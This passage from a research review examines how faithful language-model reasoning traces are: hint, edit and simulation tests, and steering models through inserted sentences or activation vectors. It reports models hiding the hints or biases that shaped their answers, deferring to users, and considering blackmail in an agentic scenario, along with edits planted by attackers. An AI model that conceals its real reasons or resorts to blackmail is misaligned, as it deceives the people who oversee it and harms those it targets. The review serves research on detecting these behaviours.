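Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of their inserted mistakes were plausible. If the other 20% left the meaning intact and changed no answers, a true rate of changed answers of 50% would appear as 40%. The paraphrases weren't exact either. One trace ends with the conclusion that light and sound have only one thing in common, that they are waves, so the answer is (C). In the paraphrase, both are waves but differ in many ways, and no option is named. Such changes should make the model less accurate, so they can't explain why its accuracy stayed the same.

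Current reasoning models often check their own work, which makes an unchanged answer harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the trace, or it may have corrected the mistake in it. A researcher can tell these apart by checking whether the wrong value appears again in the continuation.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compares two edits near the end of reasoning models' traces. Cutting off the last part had less effect on the answer than inserting a wrong value, which the models often copied. The edits affected larger models' answers less, either because these models could recover from errors or because they had memorized the answers. Copying a wrong value shows that the answer depends on the trace's conclusion, but a model could copy the value without using any earlier steps.

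Other researchers still alter individual steps. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines such edits with measurements of the model's internal states, and tests only problems the model had answered correctly. This restriction separates weak reasoning from failure at the task, but it limits the results to successful traces. Macar and colleagues object to handwritten edits in general, because the model might never have written the edited sentence at that point.

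### Adding words that the explanation should mention

Input tests change the input and let the model write its own explanation. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) add words to the input until the model's prediction changes. They count the new explanation as unfaithful if it contains none of the added words.

One of the researchers' inputs describes a man in a black suit, and the model has to decide whether this entails or contradicts "A tall person in a suit." It correctly predicts that it does neither. When they change the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the prediction changes to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But the model's explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

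They trained a small language model to write the insertions. It tries four candidates at each of four positions. They compared it with a simpler method that inserts random adjectives and adverbs. The table shows the results for one model on a dataset of entailment judgments.

| Source of the added words | Predictions changed | Changed predictions whose explanation omits the words | Unfaithful explanations among all inputs |
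|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 39% | 60% | 23% |
| Trained editor | 57% | 46% | 26% |
| Both together | 65% | 53% | 35% |

When the inserted words are random, the same model looks less faithful if we count only the inputs whose predictions changed, but slightly more faithful if we count all inputs. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the explanations omit random words more often because these words are rare in the dataset. They also expect trying more insertions to reveal more unfaithful explanations. The last column therefore measures how often a search finds a failure, not how often an ordinary edit would cause one.

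A program checks for the added words by exact match, so it would miss an explanation that refers to "the color of the suit" instead of "blue". One of the researchers read 800 explanations and found no such paraphrases, so exact matching was good enough for these models. Longer and more varied explanations may need a check that compares meaning. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) also objects that the editor has to be trained separately for each dataset.

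An added word might also change the prediction indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the input. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare and argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway. The paraphrase baseline for prompts would help, because some predictions change after almost any edit.

Their second test builds a new input from the model's explanation. In one task, the model picks which of two sentences contradicts common sense. The researchers then replace the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. This shouldn't change the model's choice if the explanation gives the real reason. Between 23% and 40% of explanations failed, depending on the model. The replacement sentence comes from the explanation, so the test can't reveal an influence that the explanation leaves out.

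### Changing one concept at a time

A single added word rarely corresponds to a whole reason. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead edited concepts, such as a patient's age or the wealth of two people. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under study then answered each version 50 times.

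The test compares two numbers for each concept. The concept's effect is the KL divergence between the model's answers to the edited and the original question, averaged over the edits. Its citation rate is the share of explanations that imply the concept influenced the answer, as judged by GPT-4o. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. A score of 1 means the citation rates rise in exact proportion to the effects.

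In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, while the rich man checks the oven temperature. The model has to choose which of them is generally incompetent, or answer "undetermined". The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
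| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34, because they use a statistical model that combines information from all the questions to reduce noise. Their 90% interval still runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so the score for a single question is very uncertain.

Swapping the men's wealth revealed a hidden bias that removing the information about wealth did not. With the original question, all three models tested almost always answered "undetermined". When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them more cautious, although their explanations mentioned only the ambiguity of the question. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely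 to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich.

Across 30 such questions about social groups, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The 90% intervals overlap widely on both sets, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each set by hand and found errors in 6% and 10%. In one question, the edit removed "man" but left "he" in the rest of the text. The patient's gender was still clear, so a test using this edit would underestimate the effect of gender.

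A well-executed removal can fail in the same way if the rest of the text implies the missing fact. One medical question describes a patient with anorexia who refuses meals and insists she is overweight. Removing the diagnosis hardly changed any model's answers, although every explanation cited it. The researchers suspect the models inferred the diagnosis from her behavior. An explanation that may be accurate then counts as unfaithful, because the edit didn't really remove what it cites. Replacing a fact partly avoids this problem, but small changes to clinical values are hard to interpret, so the researchers used only removals on the medical questions.

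### Predicting answers to related questions

A useful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do next. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability and measure it as follows:

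1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation might help to answer.
3. People decide whether the explanation entails an answer to each new question. They follow the explanation where it applies and use their own knowledge for the rest.
4. The researchers drop the questions for which the explanation entails no answer.
5. Precision is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers as people expected.

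On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. Reasoning before answering gave about the same precision as explaining afterwards. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations.

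To test whether the measure detects bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made the models defend the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%. The judgments in step 3 were less reliable. Annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.27 on a second task, choosing the better of two replies. Annotators disagreed, for example, about whether an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans also implied an answer about turtles and sharks.

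Step 4 also affects the result. People could infer an answer to only about 59% of the related yes-or-no questions, and the rest don't count towards precision. A vague explanation can therefore score well if the few predictions it supports are easy, so Chen and colleagues also measure how varied the remaining questions are.

A reader might have guessed the answers without the explanation, so high precision doesn't prove that the explanation was useful. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures the explanation's contribution by having a predictor guess the new answer once without it and once with it. If the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation raised accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

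### Removing a hint

Hint tests are a simpler alternative, in which the researcher adds a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a question and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to B and its trace doesn't mention the professor, the researcher counts the trace as unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but the comparison used only one kind of hint on one benchmark.

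Hint tests don't require anyone to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, because the researcher knows which sentence she added. But she can't be sure that the hint caused any particular answer. Suppose a model chooses B in 20% of runs without the hint and 30% with it. If the hint never turns the model away from B, two thirds of the B answers given with the hint would have occurred anyway, so a trace that ends in B without mentioning the hint may still be faithful.

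Macar and colleagues studied how an unmentioned hint affects the reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer. They kept 40 problems in which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each problem, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then performed what they call transplant resampling:

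1. Cut the trace after its first sentence.
2. Put this beginning after the same question without the hint.
3. Let the model continue 100 times and record how often it gives the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The biased reasoning therefore continued to affect the model after the hint was gone, and the model didn't immediately correct it. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many decisions, such as which fact to recall.

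The rise alone doesn't prove that the hint is responsible, because the researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also make that answer more likely as the model received more of the trace, so such traces would be a good control. Another result avoids this selection problem. Across the full collection of traces, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often with a hint, which suggests that it was less likely to reconsider.

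Du and colleagues found that a hint can also make the trace irrelevant to the answer. They gave a small reasoning model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a remark that an expert considers the person not at fault. The remark raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one step that clearly changed the probability of the final answer fell from 58% to 15%. A hint test would count a trace that mentioned the expert as faithful, even if nothing in the trace affected the answer.

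### Training a model to disclose what influenced it

If these tests measure a common property, training a model to pass one of them should help it pass the others. Hase and Potts (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In their method, a second model, the simulator, reads a trace and predicts the first model's answer to an altered question. Training rewards traces that lead to correct predictions. When a trace misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it, and training favors the rewritten version.

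Hase and Potts trained models separately on two kinds of altered questions. Cue-based questions use a hint, or cue, and the simulator has to predict the answer without it. Model-generated questions are related questions written by a language model, for example with "most" changed to "least". These resemble the questions that Chen and colleagues used, but Hase and Potts kept only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer.

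On cues, the simulator's score is the geometric mean of two rates: how often it detects a cue that changed the answer, and how often it correctly predicts that a cue had no influence. A simulator that always predicts "no influence" scores 0, even if most cues have no effect. On model-generated questions, the score is ordinary accuracy. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

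| | Cue-based questions | Model-generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical gain | 31 to 48 points across four datasets | About 2 points |
| Source of the gain | Changes in the traces | Changes in the traces on two datasets, more predictable answers on two others |
| Result on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions | A gain of about 35 points | No gain |

The gains of 35 and 2 points are on different scales, so they can't be compared exactly, but the difference is probably too large to be explained by the choice of measure. To separate the effect of the traces from that of the answers, Hase and Potts also tested a simulator given only the original answer. On one set of ethical questions, access to the trace improved accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 3 points after.

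Cues are probably easier because a model can disclose them in one sentence. For example, after training, a model that had deferred to a user's opinion wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A related question about another subject may depend on knowledge that was not needed in the original trace. This would also explain why the model-generated questions showed no gain on MMLU, which tests many separate facts.

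The training carried over to cues the models hadn't seen, but it worked much less well for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Hase and Potts found no transfer between the cue-based and model-generated questions.

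### Whether faithfulness is a single quantity

A faithfulness score is an average over the alternatives that the researcher tests. For simulation tests, we can write it as

$$F(q) = \sum_t q(t)\,m(t)$$

where $q(t)$ is the probability of testing alternative *t*, and $m(t)$ is 1 if the model behaves as its explanation implies and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model's decision to admit a patient depends on both fever and gender, but its explanation mentions only fever. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when the researcher removes the fever, and fails when she swaps the gender. If 90% of the edits concern fever, the explanation scores 90%. If 90% concern gender, it scores 10%.

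The best evidence that results depend on how the text is edited comes from comparisons within a study, where the model and the material stay the same. Atanasova and colleagues found different rates of unfaithful explanations when they inserted random words than when they used a trained editor. Matton and colleagues found different hidden influences when they removed information about wealth than when they swapped it.

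Studies also disagree about whether larger models are more faithful. Lanham and colleagues found that, on seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, and they interpret this as the smaller model being more faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, models edited a text to change their own prediction, and their success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35% on Hase and Potts's cue test before training. These studies used different models and tasks, so the alternatives may not explain the whole disagreement. No single one of them is enough to conclude that larger models are less faithful in general.

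*Lie to Me* describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. The counterfactual distribution belongs on that list. One could still argue that each test imperfectly measures a single underlying match between an explanation and the model's internal process. The lack of transfer in Hase and Potts's experiment doesn't refute this, since training can improve performance on one test without improving the ability behind it. But none of these tests measures that match directly, so a score is meaningful only together with the alternatives used to produce it.

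Chen and colleagues recommend that the people who use or develop a model choose the alternatives they care about. A hospital could base them on how its own patients differ. A developer worried that a model defers to its users would need questions with and without the user's opinion. A high score on one of these sets of alternatives would be poor evidence about the other.

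## Editing text to steer a model

Some researchers edit text to steer a model, meaning to change its behavior. One method is to insert a sentence into a reasoning trace, such as a doubt about a harmful plan, and let the model continue from there. Another is to compare texts that differ in a target attribute, find the corresponding difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and add that difference to the activations while the model writes. Both methods need texts that differ in the intended meaning, but unintended differences between the texts can also affect the result.

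### Inserting a sentence into a reasoning trace

Macar and colleagues tried to deter models from blackmail by inserting sentences into traces from the scenario with the assistant Alex. They did the same in a similar scenario that leads to whistleblowing. Each sentence expressed one of six meanings:

- an alternative: "So maybe a different approach."
- consequences: "But would that affect his decision?"
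- doubt: "But I'm not sure."
- ethics: "But is that ethical?"
- a pause: "Wait, let me think about this more carefully."
- a question: "But is this the right approach?"

The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand, took some from other models' traces, and took the rest from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model write a batch of candidates at the chosen point and kept those whose embeddings were close to the intended meaning. They inserted the sentences at the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance. Inserting them at random positions gave similar results.

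Most off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behavior.

The researchers also classified how the model responded immediately after each insertion, using the 128 characters on either side. The model could ignore the inserted sentence, acknowledge it but keep its plan, or change its plan.

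| Scenario and local effect | Resampled (on-policy) | Handwritten | Other models | Same model, other context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 11.4% | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 21.1% | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 7.1% | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 5.5% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
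| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 87.4% | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones. Most of the difference came from the models acknowledging resampled sentences more often, and they changed their plans only 2.7 percentage points more often. These local effects are too similar to explain why the outcomes differed so much.

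A change of plan can also be for the worse. After the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and considered using his affair against him. This counts as a change of plan, but it brings the model closer to the behavior the researchers wanted to prevent. The table has no column for traces without an insertion. Reasoning models often write "Alternatively" and try something else, so some of the changes would have happened anyway.

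The order was different on mathematical problems. Resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, the highest share of the four sources, compared with 9.2% for handwritten sentences. Handwritten sentences also changed the plan more often, in 64.7% of cases against 55.1%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction in mathematics depends less on its context than a change of strategy does.

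### Plausible sentences may also be more specific

A language model continues from the text alone, so a given sentence has the same effect whether a researcher or the model wrote it. Any difference in effect between off-policy sentences and the model's own must therefore come from which sentences each method selects. Macar and colleagues argue that off-policy sentences work poorly because they are unlike anything the model would have written at that point, so the model ignores or corrects them. But the sentences each method selects differ in more than plausibility.

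In one trace, the model speculates that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled next sentence, "However, that's speculative", questions that idea. A handwritten sentence in another trace, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could follow almost anything. The resampled sentence is both more plausible in its context and more specific, and either property could make it more effective.

The positions may differ too. If none of the model's candidates at a given point expresses doubt, there is no on-policy doubt to insert there. Resampled doubts may therefore come mostly from points where the model was already uncertain and a small change to the text could alter the outcome.

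In another test, an agent that could see the model's word probabilities wrote the insertions. These insertions were still less effective than resampled sentences, and Macar and colleagues conclude that a high probability is not enough. The result would also make sense if specificity matters, because "But I'm not sure" can be both probable and vague.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to arguments planted in their own reasoning or answers when they choose between options such as indie games and blockbusters. When the planted reasoning argued against its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 did not follow it in 48.6% of cases. In experiments that separated style from preference, text in a style unlike the model's own mainly made models more likely to say that they hadn't written it, while text that conflicted with their preference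 mainly made them return to their usual answer. Content therefore seems to matter more than style for whether a model follows inserted text, at least in simple choices like these.

Models also rarely notice subtle edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four reasoning models that their traces might have been edited, but the models detected edits only slightly more often than chance. When told that a step had been inserted, they found an irrelevant one in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one benchmark. They almost never located a paraphrased step. A handwritten doubt that fits the topic would probably go unnoticed too.

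Plausibility could still have an effect that the model doesn't report. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that the next-word predictions of models trained as assistants were three to four times less spread out, measured by entropy, when the models continued their own text than when they continued other text. Part of the difference came from an internal signal of how unexpected the latest word was. An implausible sentence might therefore make the continuations more varied, which could weaken a consistent shift in one direction.

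A researcher could separate the two explanations by varying specificity and plausibility independently. The table shows four made-up insertions after the idea about the passcode, with made-up blackmail rates.

| | Likely wording | Unlikely wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the passcode idea | "However, that's speculative.": 20% | "The passcode conjecture lacks corroboration.": 30% |
| General doubt | "But I'm not sure.": 50% | "Uncertainty attends this deliberation.": 55% |

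Here, wording the model is likely to produce lowers the blackmail rate by 5 to 10 percentage points and specific doubt lowers it by 25 to 30, so most of resampling's advantage would come from content. The researcher would measure plausibility as the average log-probability of the sentence's words at that point in the trace, and have people check that the two sentences in each row mean the same thing. She should use a position only if all four versions are available there, and should also run the trace with nothing inserted.

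### When an off-policy edit is the right one

Resampling can't measure the effect of text that the model would not write. If a developer plans to add the same reminder about ethics to every trace, they need to know the effect of that exact reminder, even if the model would have phrased it better. The inserted-mistake test has a similar aim, because a model might depend on a step even if it would rarely make the mistake inserted there.

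Another such question is how robust models are when a reasoning trace contains faulty output from a search tool or text planted by an attacker. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited correct traces from nine models in seven ways, including adding random characters, Wikipedia passages and wrong steps. The models usually still reached the right answer, but some edits more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

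A supposedly harmless edit, in which another model paraphrased the trace up to a certain point, also lowered accuracy and made expressions of doubt such as "wait" rarer. Von Recum and colleagues treat this as an effect of style, and they compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to confirm that the meaning was intact. But in one of their examples, a question about whether there is a simpler way to solve the problem became a statement of the simpler method, which changes the meaning if doubt is the target attribute.

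Safety researchers also use off-policy text when they start a model in the middle of a harmful plan and check whether it continues. Wang and colleagues found that in 88% of such transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 said, when asked afterwards, that someone else had written the earlier messages. If the model refuses to continue, it may be reacting to text it didn't write, and the refusal may not show what it would do after a plan it made itself. In a test on harmless transcripts, part of the apparent recognition came from hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added, so researchers should check the exact text the model receives.

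### Finding a direction from pairs of texts

The second method of steering leaves the text alone while the model is in use. The researcher first collects pairs of texts, one with the target attribute and one without it, and records the model's activations for each. The steering vector is the average difference:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-)\right]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations for text *x* at a chosen layer of the model, $x_i^+$ is the text with the attribute, and $x_i^-$ is the text without it. While the model generates text, the researcher adds a multiple of *s* to the model's activations at that layer.

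Suppose she wants a direction for doubt and uses this invented pair:

- With doubt: "Hmm, I'm not sure about that, so maybe I should convert it to decimal first."
- Without doubt: "The number has 20 bits."

The first sentence expresses doubt, but it also brings up a new topic (the conversion), is three times as long and has a more casual tone. If the activations contained one number for each of these four properties, and each differed by 1, the vector would be (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to a pure doubt vector, (1, 0, 0, 0). Adding (1, 1, 1, 1) would make the model more doubtful, but also wordier, more casual and more likely to mention conversions.

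Averaging over many pairs removes only the differences that vary in direction from pair to pair. If the topics are mixed, the vector becomes (1, 0, 1, 1), and its similarity to pure doubt rises to 0.58. Length and tone stay in the vector if the doubtful texts are always longer and more casual.

Published pairs have similar problems. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a request to draft a professional email with a request to text a friend, so the audience and the medium change too. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses stricter pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which keep the topic and length the same. But a direction computed from such pairs might represent the words "happy" and "sad" more than emotion in general, which is a common drawback of narrowing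 an intervention until it has only one version.

### How the choice of pairs changes the result

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested what happens when topic correlates with the target attribute. They built steering vectors for ten concepts, once from texts with a natural mix of topics and once from sets in which about 90% of the texts shared a topic. Each vector was the average activation for one concept minus the average over all concepts. A language model then rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on concept expression, instruction following and fluency.

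With the skewed texts, the combined score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic's direction reached 0.849, so the vector mostly represented the topic. Subtracting the topic's direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which confirms that the topic caused the drop.

This repair requires knowing which topic to remove. The researchers' own method doesn't need topic labels, because it keeps the directions in which the target concept's texts stand out and removes those in which the other concepts' texts also vary. It scored 0.543 on the skewed texts. But it can remove an unwanted feature only if that feature also varies among the other concepts' texts. For example, if only the doubtful texts are long, length would probably remain in the vector.

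Other changes to the pairs matter less. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built pairs in seven ways for each of 36 behaviors and used them to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat. To study honesty, for example, they could pair the question "Is the sky often blue?" with "Yes" and with "No". Other versions added instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behavior.

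Vectors for the same behavior had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, yet none of the seven ways of building the pairs was clearly best. All seven increased the desired behavior on average, but steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. The results depended much more on the behavior than on how the researchers built the pairs.

The two studies are compatible. The pairs in the second study used the same questions with and without the behavior, so topic could not become part of the contrast as it did in the first. The studies also measured different things. Braun and colleagues measured only how much the model preferred one of two answers, so they would not have noticed if a vector also made the model wordier. Two nearly unrelated vectors can raise the same score and still have different side effects, which would show only in the text the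 model writes.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. A researcher can check this before steering, but similar directions don't prove that the pairs isolate the target attribute. If every doubtful text is also longer and more casual, every pair's difference is the same vector, (1, 0, 1, 1). She should also build a vector from pairs that differ only in length or tone and check how similar it is to the steering vector.

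### Learning an edit from paired prompts

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) compares two prompts to measure how one added sentence affects a model. Both prompts give an author's account of an ethical conflict and ask whether the author was in the wrong. In one, the user also suggests that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, although the model mentioned it in only about a quarter of its responses.

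The researchers gave the model a finished response and recorded its next-word probabilities at every position under each of two prompts. They then trained a small network to edit the activations under one prompt so that the probabilities matched those under the other. Because the response stays the same, differences between samples don't obscure the effect of changing the prompt. However, one of the two prompts is always paired with a response the model wrote for the other.

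They measured success as the share of the original KL divergence that the edit removes. For the DeepSeek model, the edit removed 47.8%. When they instead trained the network to reproduce the activations, the network matched them better but removed only 20.4% of the divergence. For a Gemma model, this second approach could make the predictions worse. Making one text's activations resemble another's therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as if it had read the other text.

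Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the final question and through punctuation, line breaks and spaces. To confirm this in the original model, the researchers swapped in the other prompt's activations at these positions. This removed 16.2% of the divergence for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, at least twice as much as swapping the same number of random positions.

The learned edit captures every effect of the added sentence, including those of its length or of the user giving any opinion at all. One could measure how much of the edit concerns blame by training a second edit on an irrelevant sentence of the same length and a third on the suggestion that the author is in the right. Im and colleagues studied only one suggestion, so it is unclear whether other interventions work through the same parts of the text.

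### Steering a model to write texts for an experiment

Steering can also produce the alternative texts for an experiment on readers. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) had models comment on texts such as public statements at city council meetings while strengthening one of the models' internal features. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The aim is to compare texts in which a feature is strong with texts in which it is weak.

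They acknowledge that steering usually changes more than the intended feature, and call the results quasi-counterfactuals. A researcher therefore has to control for the other changes. But an embedding of the whole text also encodes the intended feature, so controlling for the embedding causes the overlap problem that Neubrander and colleagues describe.

Feldman and colleagues therefore predict each number in the embedding from the strength of the feature, subtract the prediction, and control for what is left. In simulations where the true effect was 5, this gave much less biased estimates than controlling for the full embedding. However, the researchers generated the simulated outcomes from the same adjusted embeddings they used as controls, and no people read the texts.

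A study with real readers could expose a weakness that these simulations can't. Suppose that a feature raises readers' ratings by 1 point, but steering also makes every text 20 words longer, which adds another 2 points. Because the feature predicts the extra length, the adjustment removes the length difference from the controls, and the estimated effect is 3 points instead of 1. Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias is small if the texts hardly differ in other respects given the controls, but here they still differ in length. The researcher would do better to measure length directly and compare strong and weak texts of the same length.
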